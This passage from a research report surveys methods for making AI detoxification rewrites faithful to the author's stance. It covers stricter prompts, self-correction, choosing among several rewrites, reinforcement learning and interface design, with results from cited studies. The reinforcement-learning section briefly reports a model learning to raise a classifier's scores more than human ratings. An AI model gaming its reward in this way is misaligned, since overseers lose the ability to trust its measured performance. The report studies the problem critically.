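Platforms can avoid that choice by pointing out the problem and leaving the rewriting to the author. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which reminders of a forum's norms reduced harassment, and prompts to reconsider a hurtful post improved discussions. In a web experiment with 423 people, described on the undated project page *AI-Mediated Communication for Civil Online Discussion*, showing authors a sentiment score for their draft made them about 62% more likely to revise it than a generic suggestion did. If 20% revised after the generic suggestion, about 32% would revise after seeing the score.

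The timing of an intervention may matter. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven large Reddit communities and invited people to talk to a chatbot about toxic comments they had recently posted. The 893 users in the experiment showed no significant change in behavior. Getting someone to change one sentence before posting it is easier than changing their behavior afterward.

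## What makes rewrites more faithful?

Rewording a prompt is quick. It takes more effort to have the model check its own work, choose among several rewrites, train the model, or redesign what the author sees before posting. The more laborious methods have mostly produced larger gains, but researchers have usually measured them with automatic scores that overlook moralizing and stance drift.

### Better instructions

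Asking a model to "make it respectful" is risky because the model may add respect for the council that the bike lane commenter never expressed. A stricter prompt limits what the model may change and lists what it must keep. Published prompts already contain most of the necessary phrases.

| Phrase | Prompt | Failure it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not change parts that are not toxic" | *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* | Over-editing |
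| "preserving the original viewpoint and emotional tone" | Yu and colleagues | Stance drift and over-politeness |
| "meaning as close as possible to the given sentence" | Chirkova and colleagues | Stance drift |
| "Output only the revised sentence without explanations" | Yu and colleagues | Lectures beside the rewrite |

Models seem to follow a rule better when it lists the edits they may make than when it names a quality to preserve. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Llama-3.1-8B changed 37% of the text when told to preserve the exact tone. When told to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation, it changed 6% and kept 98% of the toxicity signal. Detoxification may be harder to restrict this way than grammar correction, which has fairly clear limits, because the model has to judge which words are offensive.

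The Tatar prompt applies the same idea to detoxification. On 600 test sentences, human rewrites had an average similarity of 0.94 to the originals. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.90, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.83, Claude Opus 4.6 0.77 and GPT-5 Chat 0.73. Deleting every word on a list of insults also scored 0.90, so three of the four models changed the text more than this crude filter did. DeepSeek changed the text least of the four, but the classifier rated its rewrites as more toxic than those of the other three.

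The researchers suspect that the models know too little Tatar, especially Tatar slang. They didn't run the same models without the rule against unnecessary changes, so the rule may have helped a little or not at all.

Telling a model to output only the rewrite isn't fully reliable either. The detoxification prompt that Chirkova and colleagues published includes this instruction, yet some outputs still contained added commentary. Ordinary software can remove a standard preamble such as "Here is the polished message:", as the polishing study did, but it can't easily remove a lecture from the middle of a sentence.

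Instructions to keep the author's stance have worked least well. Röttger and colleagues found that one such instruction made no reliable difference, and the models in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* shifted opinions despite a similar instruction. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), researchers told a model to restyle model-written advice but preserve the verdict and stance. Only 36.5% of the 15,705 rewrites kept the original persona, a label for the adviser's general outlook. About a third of the "doomer" replies became "healer" replies, and the median length rose from 51 words to 116.

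Worked examples help somewhat. With instructions alone, Llama-3.1-8B refused to rewrite 278 of the 671 English sentences that Yu and colleagues used. Five examples reduced refusals to 213 and raised the average similarity of the remaining rewrites from 52 to 59 out of 100.

Examples in a prompt can also encourage unfaithful rewrites. One in the Tatar prompt turns "What a stupid person you are!" into "You are wrong!", which replaces an insult with a disagreement. Two others are more faithful. One deletes "fool" but keeps the author's five exclamation marks, and the other changes a sentence saying that only the grave will fix such animals to "Nothing will fix such people!", which still sounds furious.

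For the bike lane comment, a reasonable prompt might be: "Replace only the words that insult someone. Keep the author's opinion, certainty and anger. Don't add courtesy, advice or apologies. Return only the comment, or CANNOT REWRITE if the insult is the whole message." This combination of instructions is untested, but it doesn't ask the model to be polite.

### Asking the model to check itself

A developer can also have the model reread its text and correct it. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested this on arguments that models wrote from scratch. A model received one of 112 debate propositions and one of five stances, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and wrote an argument for that stance. The same model then read the argument in a fresh session and named the stance it expressed. The score is the share of cases where the two stances matched, and random guessing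 would score 0.2.

GPT-4o-mini scored 0.570 by default. An instruction to compare its answer with the assignment and revise it if necessary raised this to only 0.586, and worked examples raised it to 0.573. GPT-5.4 gained more as the researchers added one change at a time:

1. The default prompt scored 0.593.
2. An instruction to check and revise raised the score to 0.613.
3. Phrasing that instruction from the viewpoint of an impartial reviewer raised it to 0.637.
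4. Allowing the model a medium amount of reasoning raised it to 0.775.

Reasoning gave the largest gain, but it was tested only together with the instruction to check, so it's unclear whether a developer needs both. Reasoning also made neutral arguments harder to preserve, and the score for that stance fell from 0.721 to 0.607.

GPT-5.4 mostly erred by turning moderate opinions into extreme ones, while a detoxifier is more likely to do the opposite. Some of the mismatches also arose because GPT-5.4 misread a text's stance, and such misreading would make it hard for a model to correct that stance. Nine people labeled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about a single proposition. On average, each person's labels matched the majority's 74% of the time, while GPT-5.4's matched only 47%.

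Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, applied repeated self-correction to toxic comments in English, Chinese and Korean. A detector marks the toxic spans, and a small Llama 3.2 or Qwen 3 model uses them as guidance to rewrite the comment. Automatic metrics then score the rewrite's toxicity and its similarity to the original. If either score misses its target, the model must check for remaining toxicity and lost meaning, then write a new version, for up to three rounds.

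The table compares plain rewriting, rewriting with the marked spans, and rewriting with both the spans and self-correction. The last two columns show Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | BERTScore | Toxicity | Meaning kept (Gemini) | Toxicity removed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.87 | 4.37 |
| With marked spans | 0.90 | 0.35 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| With spans and self-correction | 0.88 | 0.25 | 3.19 | 4.66 |

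Self-correction removed more toxicity than plain rewriting by both measures. It is unclear whether it also lost meaning, because BERTScore fell slightly while Gemini's rating of meaning preservation rose slightly. For plain rewriting, the toxicity score of 0.84 suggests that the rewrites were still very offensive, but Gemini's rating suggests that they had removed most of the offence. No people rated the rewrites, so there is no good way to tell which is right. Across further rounds of self-correction, toxicity could keep falling while similarity to the original text declined.

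One published example clearly fails because the rewrite contradicts the author. The Chinese original says that disabled people are a burden to society, and the rewrite says that they are "a part of society". The original is arguably non-detoxifiable, in which case further rounds would not have produced a faithful version.

### Choosing among several rewrites

Instead of repeatedly correcting one rewrite, a program can collect several and keep the best. AMEND, which Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, described in October, does this in three steps:

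1. One small language model writes three rewrites under different instructions. As a "minimal editor", it replaces or removes only the toxic spans. As a "tone rewriter", it keeps the stance but turns hostility into firm, civil language. As a "semantic paraphraser", it may restructure the sentence but must protect facts, negations and requests.
2. Three critics score every rewrite from 0 to 1, one for toxicity, one for meaning and one for fluency. They don't know which instruction produced it.
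3. The program discards any rewrite that scores below 0.72 for meaning or 0.70 for fluency. It then ranks the others by a weighted sum.

The sum is

U = 0.55 × (1 − toxicity) + 0.30 × meaning + 0.15 × fluency.

The minimum matters because toxicity has the largest weight. Here are three rewrites of the bike lane comment, with invented scores.

| Rewrite | Toxicity | Meaning | Fluency | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
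| Local transport matters to many residents. | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.776 |
| This bike lane plan is terrible and the council should never have passed it. | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.743 |
| This bike lane plan has some weak points and the council rushed it a bit. | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.890 |

The evasive first rewrite scores 0.55 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.98 = 0.776. The faithful second rewrite scores 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.743. If these were the only two, the faithful rewrite would win only because the evasive one falls below the minimum for meaning.

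But the softened third rewrite passes the 0.72 threshold and easily beats the faithful one. That threshold stops a model from changing the subject, but not necessarily from weakening the opinion. Raising it to 0.85 would exclude the softened version here, but might also reject good rewrites that the critic underrates.

Wang compared the methods on 100 sentences from the ParaDetox dataset. The joint score multiplies three measures for each sentence: whether it contains no words from a list of toxic terms, how many words it shares with a human rewrite, and a simple check for flaws such as odd punctuation and leftover deletion marks.

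| Method | Free of listed words | Overlap with human rewrite | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal editor alone | 59% | 0.778 | 0.462 |
| Tone rewriter alone | 75% | 0.710 | 0.539 |
| Semantic paraphraser alone | 70% | 0.728 | 0.514 |
| Best of the three | 80% | 0.738 | 0.589 |
| Best of the three, up to three rounds | 81% | 0.740 | 0.595 |

Choosing among three kinds of rewrite worked clearly better than relying on any one of them. A small edit was usually good enough, but not always. Among the first-round choices for toxic inputs, the program picked the minimal editor's version 57% of the time, the tone rewriter's 36% and the paraphraser's 7%.

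Further rounds added almost nothing. In one case, the first round reduced the toxicity score to 0.08 and the second raised it to 0.78. Wang therefore built a shorter version, AMEND Lite, that allows only one repair. If the winning rewrite still contains toxic spans, the minimal editor edits them, and the program accepts the repair only if it meets the minimums and reduces the toxicity or the number of toxic spans. On another 100 sentences, AMEND Lite had a joint score of 0.660, compared with 0.611 for the version with up to three rounds.

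These measures are weak evidence of faithfulness. Simply masking the listed words gave an overlap of 0.751 with the human rewrites, higher than the 0.738 for the best of the three, even though leaving gaps in a sentence does not make it more faithful. There were no human raters.

It's also unclear how much the minimum for meaning contributes, because Wang didn't rank the same rewrites without it. One small model, a compressed Qwen3.5-4B, writes the rewrites and acts as all three critics, so it may miss errors in its own rewrites. Hiding the instructions from the critics doesn't solve that. A stronger, separate critic might, but it would require more computation. AMEND Lite already needed about nine requests and 38 seconds per sentence on Wang's computer, which is acceptable for cleaning a dataset but far too slow for a game chat.

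Other systems choose from larger pools without requiring a minimum. The Tatar system generates 180 rewrites of each sentence and keeps the one with the best combined score for neutrality and similarity. Its joint score on the 600 Tatar sentences was 0.695, compared with 0.636 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.825 for human rewrites. But it selects rewrites with the same kind of toxicity classifier and the same similarity measure that the test uses, which gives it an advantage over systems that don't. *Detoxification for LLM* describes a related approach that generates rewrites at several levels of randomness and reranks them.

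Reranking is only as good as the scores it uses. Röttger and colleagues reranked paragraphs with a model trained on readers' impressions, which reduced the distortion they were targeting. A detoxifier could do the same with a model trained on people's judgments of stance and anger, but someone would first have to collect those judgments.

### Training on a reward for meaning

A developer who controls the model can train it to produce better rewrites. Reinforcement learning is attractive because it needs no human-written rewrites. The model generates a rewrite, scoring programs grade it, and training makes high-scoring rewrites more likely.

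*LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya et al., 2024) used this method on arguments from reviews and online forums. Its target was broader than toxicity, because an argument could count as inappropriate if it was too emotional, if it was hard to understand or if its writer showed no interest in other people's opinions. The model was therefore free to add and delete content.

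They started with an early instruction-following LLaMA model. The reward was a weighted sum of scores for appropriateness and similarity to the original, with a penalty if the model moved too far from its starting behavior. They trained four versions on arguments that a classifier had labeled inappropriate, using different weights for the two scores in each version.

Fifteen native English speakers then judged rewrites of 225 arguments, with five people judging each one. They rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate the rewrites were and how well they preserved the meaning. They also compared rewrites in pairs, and the researchers used these comparisons to rank the rewrites from 1 (best) to 6.

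| Version | Appropriate, by classifier | Appropriateness, by people | Meaning, by people | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 62% | 3.22 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| Reward for appropriateness only | 96% | 3.77 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| More weight on appropriateness | 93% | 3.50 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| Equal weights | 83% | 3.15 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| More weight on similarity | 37% | 2.70 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
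| Human rewrites | 77% | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

People gave the best average rank to the version that preserved the least meaning, even ahead of the human rewrites. The version that preserved the most came last for about half of the arguments. These results make it less likely that collecting readers' preferences will produce faithful rewrites. Readers have good reason to prefer a more pleasant version of a hostile argument, and they lose nothing if the author's point disappears.

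The annotators noticed some of the damage. Their comments mention rare cases in which the top-ranked version flipped or neutralized the stance, either by changing a single word, such as "not" to "is", or by adding counterarguments and concluding that both sides had a point. Ziegenbein and colleagues found this especially relevant for short arguments, which give the model less text to work from, and most toxic comments are also short. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only the reader's view and that changing a text without its writer's agreement is ethically doubtful.

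Another danger is that a model learns to raise the classifier's scores more than readers' ratings, as the version with equal weights apparently did. Training increased the share of its rewrites classified as appropriate from 62% to 83%, but people's average rating for appropriateness went from 3.22 to 3.15, and their rating for meaning fell from 4.17 to 3.38. The model's average rank did improve slightly, though.

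Yu and colleagues adapted the approach to toxic sentences in 2025 and added a first stage with human-written pairs. Their method works like this:

1. They took 20% of the ParaDetox training pairs, 2,186 in all, and removed those in which the two sentences had a similarity below 0.5. That left 2,011 pairs.
2. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the human rewrites in those pairs.
3. For each toxic sentence in the full training set, the model then wrote four rewrites. Each earned a reward of 5 × (probability of being non-toxic) + similarity.
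4. Training made rewrites with above-average rewards for their group more likely, and a penalty kept the model close to its state after the second step.

The next table shows each stage's contribution separately. The similarity scores exclude refusals, while the share of outputs passing the toxicity classifier counts them as failures.

| Training | Passed toxicity classifier | Similarity | Refusals (of 671) |
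|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 52 | 278 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 78% | 70 | 99 |
| Human pairs, then reinforcement learning | 95% | 82 | none reported |
| Filtered pairs, then reinforcement learning | 96% | 82 | none reported |

Training evidently solved most of this model's refusal problem, and even a small number of human-written pairs helped a lot. Filtering the pairs helped little. By these scores, the fully trained model removed toxicity as well as human writers did and stayed closer to the original wording.

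Compared with ordinary training on all of the human pairs, the two-stage method mainly improved safety. The share of rewrites that passed the classifier rose from 86% to 96%, while similarity fell from 83.1 to 82.4. The reward for meaning therefore let the model remove more toxicity with very little loss of similarity, but it did not make rewrites more faithful than imitation did.

The weight of 5 on non-toxicity can also favor evasive rewrites. Raising the probability of being non-toxic by 0.12 adds 0.6 points to the reward, as much as raising similarity by 0.6. Suppose an evasive rewrite scores 0.98 for non-toxicity and 0.30 for similarity, while a faithful one scores 0.60 and 0.90. The evasive rewrite gets a reward of 5.20 and the faithful one 3.90. If the classifier instead gives the faithful rewrite 0.97 for non-toxicity, its reward rises to 5.75, higher than the evasive one's. Training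 therefore works well as long as the classifier doesn't mistake blunt criticism for toxicity. Yu and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 7, and similarity changed by only about 2 points, so evasion doesn't seem to have been common in their data.

The method did less well on unfamiliar text. On a test set with web addresses, usernames and emoji, only 71% of the trained Llama model's rewrites passed the toxicity classifier. Yu and colleagues also report that the method handles implicit insults badly. They did not have people rate the rewrites.

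Better training examples may be the more direct fix for over-politeness, given how much they helped the small Llama model in the ToxiRewriteCN project. A reward could also score tone separately, as it now does meaning, but this would require a classifier that can tell anger from abuse.

### Showing authors what changed

All of these methods will still produce some bad rewrites. A good interface helps the author catch them, and it works with any model.

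The simplest feature marks every change. For the bike lane comment, the author would see "idiotic" crossed out beside "terrible", and "are morons for passing it" crossed out beside "should never have passed it". If the model had replaced the whole sentence, the author would see almost everything crossed out, which is itself a warning. Marking would also expose an added lecture, because it would have no counterpart in the original.

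There is evidence that people want a tool's changes to their text marked, but not yet that marking protects their opinions. *PeerPen* (2026) describes a tool that suggests additions to supportive comments on Reddit. The most frequent complaint, from five participants, was that the tool didn't mark where a suggestion would go in their draft. A simple test of whether marking protects opinions would be to plant small stance changes in some rewrites and count how many writers notice them with and without marking.

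A tool can also offer several rewrites. The assistant in the gun-law conversations did so, but all its options were conciliatory, and nobody compared offering several with offering one. It would be more useful to offer options that keep different amounts of the anger. AMEND already produces something similar with its minimal editor, tone rewriter and paraphraser, and could show all three outputs instead of selecting one. An author who sees a blunt version next to a polite one would at least know that courtesy is optional. Nobody seems to have tested such a range of options for toxic comments.

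Author approval is the most studied safeguard, but it works only partly. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) readily accepted suggestions that they only loosely agreed with. One explained that the suggestions "just kind of didn't contradict" the planned text. But in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024), some participants objected to how a model had framed a divisive issue. Authors can evidently catch a wrong emphasis, at least when they care about the subject.

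Approval would probably work better if the prompt described a specific change. "This version sounds less certain than yours. Is that what you want?" makes the author think about the stance, while "Use this version?" invites a quick yes. Röttger and colleagues found that general warnings made no difference, but a warning about a specific sentence might do better. The tool would need a reliable stance check to avoid constant false alarms.

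Finally, the tool should be able to report that it can't rewrite a comment. Many prompts don't allow this. With the Tatar prompt, the model must return "the shortest and emotionally closest phrase" if a sentence contains only swearing, even though there is no message to keep. AMEND comes closer to allowing it, because it accepts no rewrite if none meets the minimums for meaning and fluency, and records the one that came closest as a starting point for later repair.

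Wang doesn't count such cases. ParaDetox is poorly suited to finding them because its pairs contain only sentences that people managed to rewrite. A proper test would mix those sentences with non-detoxifiable ones and measure both kinds of error, as Ke and colleagues began to do in their work on filtering. A rewrite might also miss the minimums only because the model was too weak, so the tool shouldn't tell authors that their comment can't be detoxified.

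A useful message would be specific, such as "I couldn't remove the insult without changing your point. You can edit the comment yourself or leave it out." Unlike a false refusal, it follows a real attempt and includes the reason for the failure.
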